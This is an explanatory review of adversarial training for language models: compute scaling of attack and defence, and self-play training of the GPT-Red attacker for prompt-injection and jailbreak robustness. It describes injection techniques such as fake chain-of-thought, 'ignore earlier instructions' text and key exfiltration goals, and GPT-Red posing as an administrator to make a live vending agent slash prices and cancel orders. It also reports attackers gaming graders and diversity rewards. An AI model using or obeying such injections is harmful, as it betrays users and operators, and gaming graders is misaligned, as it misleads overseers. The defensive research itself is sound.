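Researchers are still studying why resistance to impossible inputs should protect against real ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on how models learn from examples in their prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result from 2025 that the length of the suffixes a model was protected against grew with the square of the suffix length used in training, so doubling the training length would cover attacks about four times as long.

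### What a newer attack found

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding-space training against an attack developed after that training method was published. The attack gives a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and has it write a request that would plausibly lead to that answer. The resulting prompts read more like natural requests than like optimised strings, and they often work on several models.

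The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful requests, with several answers sampled per request. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of the study's five attacks succeeded. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with attacks on real tokens. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), Hu and colleagues' method, applies embedding attacks to prompts written by a diffusion model.

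| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT, slightly modified | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

CAT cut GCG's success rate to almost zero but barely lowered the diffusion attack's. The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5 14B, where GCG succeeded 9% of the time after CAT and the diffusion attack succeeded 92% of the time. These models would have seemed safe if they had been tested only with GCG.

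DAT did far better, but its training prompts came from the same method as the strongest attack in the test, so the 32% doesn't measure robustness to a held-out attack. The embedding attack still contributed to DAT's robustness. When the model was trained on the diffusion prompts alone, GCG succeeded 20% of the time, and an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

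All three methods reduced Llama 3's compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 66% to about 46%.

### Measuring how robustness scales

Each of these studies tested a few models at a few levels of effort. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size, attack computation and defence computation together. They used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a more capable family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They used adversarial training only on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

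Most of the tasks were classification with two possible answers. The models decided whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations was more helpful or less harmful, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. An attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 chat models answered or refused harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and another model judged their answers.

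All three attacks added a suffix to the input. RandomToken tried random ten-token suffixes until one worked or its budget ran out. GCG optimised a ten-token suffix separately for each input. BEAST built a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each stage, and needed no gradients.

In each round of adversarial training, the program attacked 200 examples, targeting the current model, and added them to a growing pool. It then trained the model on 1,000 examples. At most 800 came from the pool, chosen with a preference for recent attacks and those with the highest loss. The number of GCG steps rose from 8 in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded against the later models. To keep total computation similar across model sizes, the smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5.

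### What more computation bought each side

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Ten steps of GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's classification of nearly every film review, but changed the largest model's classification of fewer than 20%. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness within six families of chat models.

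Attack computation had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where a and b depend on the model and the task. While success is rare, the rate grows as κ to the power a. With a = 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the computation would raise a 1% success rate to about 2%.

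Adversarial training made attacks succeed less often, but their success rate still rose steadily as the attacker used more computation, without levelling off. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computation of a Pythia model's pretraining (the initial training on general text) succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

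Five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of a 128-step attack from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas PGD training had lowered image classifiers' accuracy on clean images by several points.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each run of a larger model takes more computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated both trends by reanalysing the published results for eight Pythia models on spam. The target was to hold a 128-step GCG attack to a 10% success rate without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. The computation needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the number of examples shrank as size to the power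 −0.42. By these estimates, the largest model, with about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, needed about 33 times the computation and a twelfth of the examples.

Pretraining computation grows faster with model size than the defence's does, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponent may partly reflect the experiment's design, since the number of rounds and how quickly the attack grew both changed with model size. It also applies only to protection against GCG, the attack that supplied the training examples.

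### Transfer to other attacks and positions

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker attack. Training against attacks of up to 64 steps also helped against attacks of 128 steps.

Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. GCG still succeeded up to about 75% of the time against the small Pythia models trained on RandomToken, down from above 95% before that training, and the larger models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that a very weak model can become somewhat more robust through simple rules about odd suffixes, but that a larger model needs harder examples to improve.

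The researchers also changed where the attack appeared in the text. When the adversarial tokens sat 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam detection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model size was reliably robust, though this test took a lot of computation and was run with only one random seed. Results also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters withstood the attack at the 90% position on spam detection but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

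### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker must spend per input to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changes as the defender trains for longer. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales, where the points for each model size lie roughly on a line. If D is the defence computation and A the attack computation, a line with slope s means

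$$\log A = \log c + s \log D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A = c\,D^{s}$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the attacker's cost. At every size they studied, the slope was below 1.

If the slope were 0.6, an illustrative value unrelated to Canale's exponent, a defender using ten times as much compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by 10^0.6, or about 4. Using a hundred times as much would multiply it by about 16. To make the attacker need ten times as much, the defender would have to use about 46 times as much. If both sides used ten times as much, an attacker that started with just enough for a 2% success rate would have about 2.5 times what it needs for that rate, so its success rate would rise.

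Training one model for longer cannot by itself give the defender the advantage, because the ratio of attack computation to defence computation, A/D = c·D^(s−1), falls as D grows whenever s is below 1. But c rose with model size, so larger models took more computation to attack at the same defence computation. Howe and colleagues argue that if this continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. They did not reach such a model, and the slopes were lower still when the attack or its position differed from those used in training.

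In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier Pythia results, the paper's co-author Gleave (2024) had described the computation needed for attack and defence as growing in proportion, which would be a slope of 1. But defence still took orders of magnitude more computation than attack, and Gleave called the balance "still very offense dominated". Gleave also doubted that increasing model size would help much, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

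However, a developer does adversarial training once per model, while attackers must compute a new attack for each input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who needs only one success, on any input, must try about 50 inputs on average. An attacker who needs a particular email to pass a spam filter cannot switch to other inputs and must use more computation on that email.

Training that takes less computation could help the defender too. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient source of training examples and that embedding-space methods might change the slopes. A method that gave the same robustness for 1/299 of the computation would shift the whole line in the defender's favour, even if its slope stayed the same. But the diffusion attack's 88% success rate against CAT suggests that such methods may protect against fewer kinds of attack.

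### From classifiers to assistants and agents

Studying classifiers made these measurements practical. A spam classifier's answer can be scored as right or wrong, whereas someone has to judge whether an assistant's answer is harmful. Small models also do most of the classification tasks well, so researchers can compare models over three orders of magnitude in size. The results apply most directly to the filters around assistants, many of which are classifiers.

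There is less evidence on assistants. In the StrongREJECT test, Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG better with each increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because Qwen's developers had already given the models safety training, from which larger models learn more efficiently. Howe and colleagues did not adversarially train these models themselves.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three of the same chat models and measured how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. GCG needed 20 times as much for the model with 7 billion parameters as for the one with 0.5 billion. Much of that increase arose because each GCG step takes more computation on a larger model. A less computationally demanding attack, which wraps the request in ready-made templates, needed only 2.8 times as much for the larger model and still succeeded against it 94% of the time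 within ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG only ten steps and did no adversarial training, but they consider their results consistent with the findings of Howe and colleagues.

One of their comparisons does involve a model trained on attacks. The developers of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL used reinforcement learning to train it to resist adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate within ten attempts fell from 98% against the original Qwen3-4B to 75% against the SafeRL version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Training against fluent attacks had left the model weaker against computed ones, whereas R2D2's training on computed attacks had helped against both kinds, though less against fluent ones.

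An agent may encounter planted instructions anywhere in a web page or file, a difficulty that suffix experiments mostly leave out. The Pythia classifiers trained on suffixes were not reliably protected against attack text at the start of the input. Neither Canale's reanalysis nor the chat-model tests measured how much more computation an attacker needs as developers adversarially train an assistant or an agent, so the slope below 1 has so far been shown only for classifiers.

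## Training an attacking model together with the defender

An attacking model can keep what it learns from one task in its weights and use it on the next, whereas a computed attack such as GCG starts afresh on every input. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, describes such an attacker as a policy that developers train across many tasks. The attacker also writes mostly ordinary text, which got past models trained on altered embeddings far more often than computed suffixes did.

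OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the largest attacker of this kind, against defenders that were learning at the same time. The method builds on about four years of work on simpler setups.

### From fixed targets to self-play

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to find another's failures. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), they used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned the most. The attacker earned a reward when its prompt drew a reply that a classifier rated as toxic.

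Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same task, and attack i receives a reward rᵢ. The training program then gives each attack an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that one attack in a group of eight succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The successful attack has an advantage of about 2.65, and each failure has one of about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

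*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a cold-start problem in attackers trained against frontier models. Its remedy is to train the attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust targets, and the choice of intermediate targets was critical. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes two other remedies. RL-Hammer (2025) uses graded rewards from several target models, and AutoInject (2026) scores attacks by comparing them with one another.

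All these attackers train against a fixed target. In multi-round red teaming, developers train the target on the attacks found so far, then train the attacker against the improved target, and repeat. *SEAS* (2024) trained both models for three rounds and reports that the target ended about as secure as GPT-4 and that the attacker also improved markedly.

Self-play removes the separate rounds. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, in which one role gains exactly what the other loses.

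Game theory shows what such training could achieve at best. Let V(φ, θ) be the rate at which an attacker φ succeeds against a defender θ. The pair (φ\*, θ\*) is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing alone:

$$V(\varphi, \theta^*) \;\le\; V(\varphi^*, \theta^*) \;\le\; V(\varphi^*, \theta) \quad \text{for all } \varphi, \theta$$

Suppose some defender θ could resist every attack. The right-hand side is then zero, so the success rate at equilibrium is also zero. The left-hand inequality implies that no attacker can beat θ\*.

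In practice, training the attacker and defender together may never reach an equilibrium. Each update changes a model only slightly, so the two can keep cycling through the same strategies, or stop at a point where the attacker fails to find an improvement that exists. The game also has a useless solution, because a defender that refuses every request resists every attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore adds ways to balance the defender's safety against its usefulness. It also trains the attacker on its own first, because an attacker that always loses would have no signal to learn from.

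### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red is allowed to edit a tool response or a few ordinary files, but not files that have authority over the agent, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. In some tasks, the attack must also follow the tool response's format or stay within a length limit.

The threat model gives the attacker much more feedback than an outsider attacking a commercial product would usually get. After a query, Wallace and colleagues sometimes let GPT-Red read everything the defender did in response, and often let it see the probabilities the defender assigned to its own tokens. Unlike a plain record of success or failure, these probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding.

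GPT-Red works with a terminal and a query tool. It writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file to the query tool, which inserts the text in its assigned place, runs the defender, and returns the result with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It can also write a program that tests many variants at once, which saves space in its context window. In one task, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Some tasks let it build up an attack over several turns of conversation.

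Training improved GPT-Red's use of the tool. At the same number of queries, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same tool, and it tended to make more queries.

### The self-play loop

Both sides start as models that are already good at step-by-step reasoning. Each iteration then has seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment, made up of a conversation and a set of files, and one of the defenders.
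2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
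5. The program inserts the submitted attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The program works out a reward for each side.
7. It updates both models by reinforcement learning.

In the min-max formula, the third step is the inner search and the seventh includes the outer one. The seventh step also trains the attacker, so the inner search should improve during training.

A defender's behaviour varies from run to run, so an attack that worked once in the trials may fail in the attempt that counts. Discarding the trials therefore favours attacks that work reliably.

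Wallace and colleagues made most of the environments from tasks OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web search, email, calendars, function calls and programming. The training program interrupts a task and lets the attacker edit one part of what the defender is about to read. Adding tasks for new skills therefore also provides new attack environments. For attacks through images, GPT-Red uses an image generator and must submit a finished picture, such as a false receipt. A picture that replaces a real one must preserve the facts the defender needs for the user's task.

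### Two rewards, and the checks on them

In indirect injections, the defender must also finish the user's task, so its reward is usually not the exact opposite of the attacker's. A defender that stops the task whenever it suspects an attack keeps the attacker from earning a reward but does not earn the full reward itself, which removes the incentive to refuse everything.

Direct injections are closer to a zero-sum game, because the attacker's success is often the defender's failure. The defender might have to keep a PIN secret or answer in a fixed format, and a short program can check whether it did.

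For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Two filters block easy ways for the attacker to raise the score. The first rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user no new information. The second rejects prompts that no real user would plausibly write.

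Some simple tricks still worked. In one task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this. A defender that trains on them learns about the grader's quirks as well as about real attacks.

### Why one defender was not enough

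In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse, reusing a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues then added more defenders, particularly ones highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. They also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many of these replayed attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

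Training only the attacker had a similar drawback. These attackers learned mainly to break the defender they trained against. Compared with attackers trained through self-play, they were less effective against other defenders and more prone to mode collapse.

In self-play, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker bluntly ordered the defender to ignore earlier instructions. Later it used what Wallace and colleagues call fake chain-of-thought, planted text that imitates the defender's own reasoning so that the defender treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had not lost its older skills.

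GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has published. OpenAI mixed in some ordinary training tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities.

### Frozen attackers compared with a learning one

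Wallace and colleagues also tested directly whether a better attacker produces a more robust defender. They trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers. The first was a language model only prompted to attack, and the second was a prompted model that could query the defender and refine its attacks. Both were frozen, meaning their weights did not change. The third attacker learned through self-play.

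The researchers then measured each defender's average resistance to direct injections on held-out tests. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, and its robustness rose almost steadily during training.

Of the evidence on language models, this experiment is closest to the comparison of FGSM with PGD in image classifiers, because only the attacker changed. However, it covers only direct injections, and most of OpenAI's tests for these use attacks collected from its own attacking models, which may favour a defender trained against a similar model. The main exception is Tensor Trust, a set of attacks that people wrote for an online game. The self-play attacker also benefited from extra computation, because it was training throughout.

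The experiment also did not test an attacker that had finished its training before the defender's began. Neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack, so the result shows that training the attacker helps, but not that the two models must learn at the same time. An attacker trained beforehand might have done as well, and OpenAI used an attacker of this kind on GPT-5.6.

### GPT-Red against people and working agents

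OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating the scenarios of a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (July 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

The gap is due partly to the query tool and partly to GPT-Red's training, because GPT-5.5 also did much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, as people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still find failures that GPT-Red misses.

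In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten new scenarios. They could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they learned in one to the others. The two did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real system, which an outside attacker would have had to reconstruct. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The successful message included false information that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

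### How GPT-5.6 trained on the attacks

GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the self-play run. OpenAI says in its announcement that it finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's weights therefore stayed fixed while GPT-5.6 learned to resist its attacks. OpenAI calls the process a flywheel, in which each model helps train a better attacker, which then helps train the next model, but each cycle takes a model generation.

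Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for training earlier releases. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 predates it either way, so it serves as the baseline in several comparisons.

Developers commonly attack a model first and train it afterwards. *PIPETTE* describes developers in industry running an automated red-teamer against a model before release, then training the model on the injections that worked. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini on the results of automated attacks that adapt to it. Wallace and colleagues group this study with earlier work that relied on prompted attackers, or on attackers trained for narrow goals in few environments.

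The training described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) has been cited as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. In such training, the inputs come from people, prompted models or attacks on real products. OpenAI's environments for browser agents include screenshots like those its ChatGPT Atlas agent reads. The attacker can change only a set region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a block of comments.

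*PISmith* (2026), which presents another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, argues for training the attacker alongside the target during the target's safety training. The target would then always face the strongest current attacker instead of a fixed set of attacks. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this only for the defenders that GPT-Red practised on.

### Training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones

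A model trained on an attacker's output may have memorised it, so Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen in training. They ran each attack several times against a defender model and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half and was tested on the stronger half.

The split withheld the most effective attacks from training and kept them for the test. This makes the test harder than the training, so a good result cannot come from memorising particular texts. But the same attacker produced both the training and test attacks, so they may share patterns. If stronger training attacks give more robust models, withholding the most effective ones may also have left GPT-5.6 less robust than it could have been.

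Other tests moved further from the training data. The researchers held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search or function calling, and the whole area of agentic coding. Across the strong attacks and the held-out datasets and areas, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Its results varied widely from one test to another:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
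|---|---|
| Contest attacks written by people, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking the contest scenarios afresh | under 4% |
| Collected fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and held-out datasets and areas | 11% to just under 50% |

Resistance rose most against fake chain-of-thought attacks: GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Exposure to GPT-Red cannot be credited with the whole gain, because the two models differ in many other ways, but GPT-5.1 already had substantial robustness training of other kinds.

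The 0.05% means about one failure in 2,000 attacks. This is an average over easy and difficult attacks, all from the attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on. The Next Web reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

In the contest scenarios, none of the static attacks that people had written in 2025 still worked against GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red, which could query the model and adapt its attempts, still succeeded occasionally. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of these stronger injections succeed, so a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. This rate counts individual attempts, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 counts scenarios, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI ran the test without its products' additional safeguards, so the 3.8% may overstate the danger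 to users.

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more or doing less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

### A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6

The tests don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained from scratch to break it. GPT-Red was trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. When it attacks GPT-5.6, it can adjust its text from one query to the next, but it was never rewarded for beating that model. The other sets of automated attacks came from related OpenAI attackers, and the human attacks predate GPT-5.6.

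The self-play experiments give reason to expect that a new attacker would do better. Attackers trained against a single unchanging defender specialised in that defender. This was a drawback for OpenAI, which wanted a general-purpose attacker, but it would suit an adversary interested in one product. Part of GPT-5.6's gain in robustness to GPT-Red could be specific to GPT-Red, much as image classifiers trained on FGSM resisted that attack almost perfectly but failed against PGD.

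An attacker trained together with the defender would have difficulty getting started. If it succeeded as rarely as GPT-Red does with direct injections, only about one in 250 groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from. At GPT-Red's rate for indirect injections, about one group in four would. A new attacker would do worse than GPT-Red at first, so it would probably need the kind of curriculum that *Climbing the Hill* proposes. With that curriculum, the paper's attacker broke frontier models and the best available defences, then succeeded against new models and benchmarks without further training.

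The computation needed to train an attacker is another obstacle. OpenAI trained GPT-Red in one of its largest training runs and does not release the model. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its lead developers, said of training a comparable attacker, "It's not a trivial thing that someone could easily do." But an attacker that has to beat only one model in a few kinds of task would not need GPT-Red's range, and might take much less computation to train.

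Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. A low success rate in these areas is weaker evidence that the defender is robust, because the attacker may just be weak there.

### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI used the same approach on a larger scale for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's resistance to indirect injections on the GPT-Red tests was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

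An outside test showed a smaller gain. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks from its own contests. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell about threefold on this test, compared with about eighteenfold on OpenAI's. Allowing 15 attempts raises the success rate, but at the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's test, 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks thus seem to have exploited weaknesses that the GPT-Red tests largely missed, even though the contests took place months before Astra's release, so the attacks could not have been tailored to it.

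For jailbreaks, OpenAI began to test with attackers not used in training. One such attacker supplied half the prompts in its fixed test. In a second test, held-out attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns, and OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which is stronger evidence of robustness than a high score against GPT-Red. However, the tests covered jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and neither used an attacker trained specifically to break Astra.

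The smaller GPT-6 models improved less. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, gives the October 2026 figures. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, both close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.23%. They resisted 99.99% and 99.79% of direct injections, respectively.

Robustness does not always rise from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and partly compensated by adjusting the point at which they refuse high-risk requests.

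## Keeping the training attacks varied

Automated attackers tend to reuse whatever has worked, which is why OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. Because of this repetition, an attacker with a higher success rate doesn't necessarily make the defender more robust. In *PIPETTE*, one attacker broke twice as many tasks as another, but the training data it produced was no more useful, and possibly less so.

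### Two attackers as sources of training data

The experiment compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write indirect prompt injections. The researchers ran each method for 250 training steps on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Each pair combines an ordinary user task with a harmful task that the injected text is meant to make the agent perform. The attacks targeted two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B (here Llama-8B).

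The researchers kept every injection that worked and trained the target agent on them in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learns to take the same actions on an attacked input as the original model took on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward if it completes the user's task without performing the harmful one.

They tested the trained agents on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. The other two, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and a genetic search, are adaptive. In both, an attacking model rewrites the injection after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task pair.

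On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training pairs at least once and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. On Llama-8B, the shares of pairs broken were closer, at 27.32% and 25.18%. The table gives each trained agent's worst-case attack success rate, the highest of its three rates on the test pairs.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
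|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, SFT | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three settings out of four. The exception was SFT on Qwen3-4B.

With 40 test pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the largest gap is 19 broken pairs against 11. A simple 95% interval for the difference, which treats the two tests as independent, is

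$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.21$$

or about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both agents faced the same 40 pairs, however, so the tests were not independent. If the 11 pairs were all among the 19, the other eight would all point the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two groups did not overlap at all, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time.

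The other three gaps are only one or two pairs, too small to rank the attackers. The researchers also chose the 40 pairs from those on which static attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random sample. The experiment shows fairly clearly that PISmith's much higher success rate on Qwen3-4B brought no visible gain in robustness, but the evidence that its attacks made worse training data is weaker.

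### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

*PIPETTE* attributes the result partly to mode collapse. A successful injection earns a reward of 1 whether or not its trick is new. Once the attacker has a reliable trick, most attempts at other approaches fail and receive a negative advantage, so training discourages them.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that its attacker usually settled on the same pattern for every goal. One run produced a fixed opening and closing that worked when placed around any harmful request, so an adversary could have reused the template without the model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, which suggests that pooling several runs could add some variety.

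The problem can begin before the attacker has found anything reliable. *PISmith* describes how an attacker facing a strong defence copies the details of its few early successes. Its entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice of words is, then falls, and it stops searching before it finds a strategy that works broadly. PISmith therefore adds a bonus for entropy whenever entropy drops below a set level. If r̄ is the average reward and τ a threshold, the weight of the bonus while r̄ is below τ is

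$$\beta(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}$$

The weight is highest when every attack fails and falls to its base value as the average reward rises to τ, so the attacker keeps searching until it starts to win. But *PIPETTE* points out that the pressure to explore eases as soon as the attacker has one working strategy. Varied wording is also enough to keep entropy high, even if the strategy stays the same.

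Wen and colleagues rewarded the attacker directly for variety. They measured the similarity between attacks by shared word sequences, by embeddings, or by using another language model as a judge. The attacker improved its score on whichever measure they rewarded, and its attacks still worked at least 97% of the time. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found mostly the same strategy. The attacker varied its capital letters and phrasing when rewarded for different words, and put an irrelevant question before the same request when rewarded for different embeddings. The irrelevant questions also misled the judge, whose similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01.

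*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) had already rewarded an attacker for diversity as well as success. One version of the attacker succeeded in 32% of indirect injections, and training over several steps brought its diversity close to that of a model prompted for attacks. The paper also measured diversity by comparing embeddings, and it included sample attacks because diversity is hard to measure.

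### What a narrow collection does to the defender

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), an earlier paper by the team behind PIPETTE, He, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks plus injections from RL-Hammer. The RL-Hammer injections clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

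That rise is about 21 more successes in 420 test cases, which could be due to chance. The same training cut the average success rate of the unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of a genetic search from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on the narrow collection therefore helped, but unevenly, and the genetic search, which could try new approaches, still succeeded often.

### Measuring strategies instead of wording

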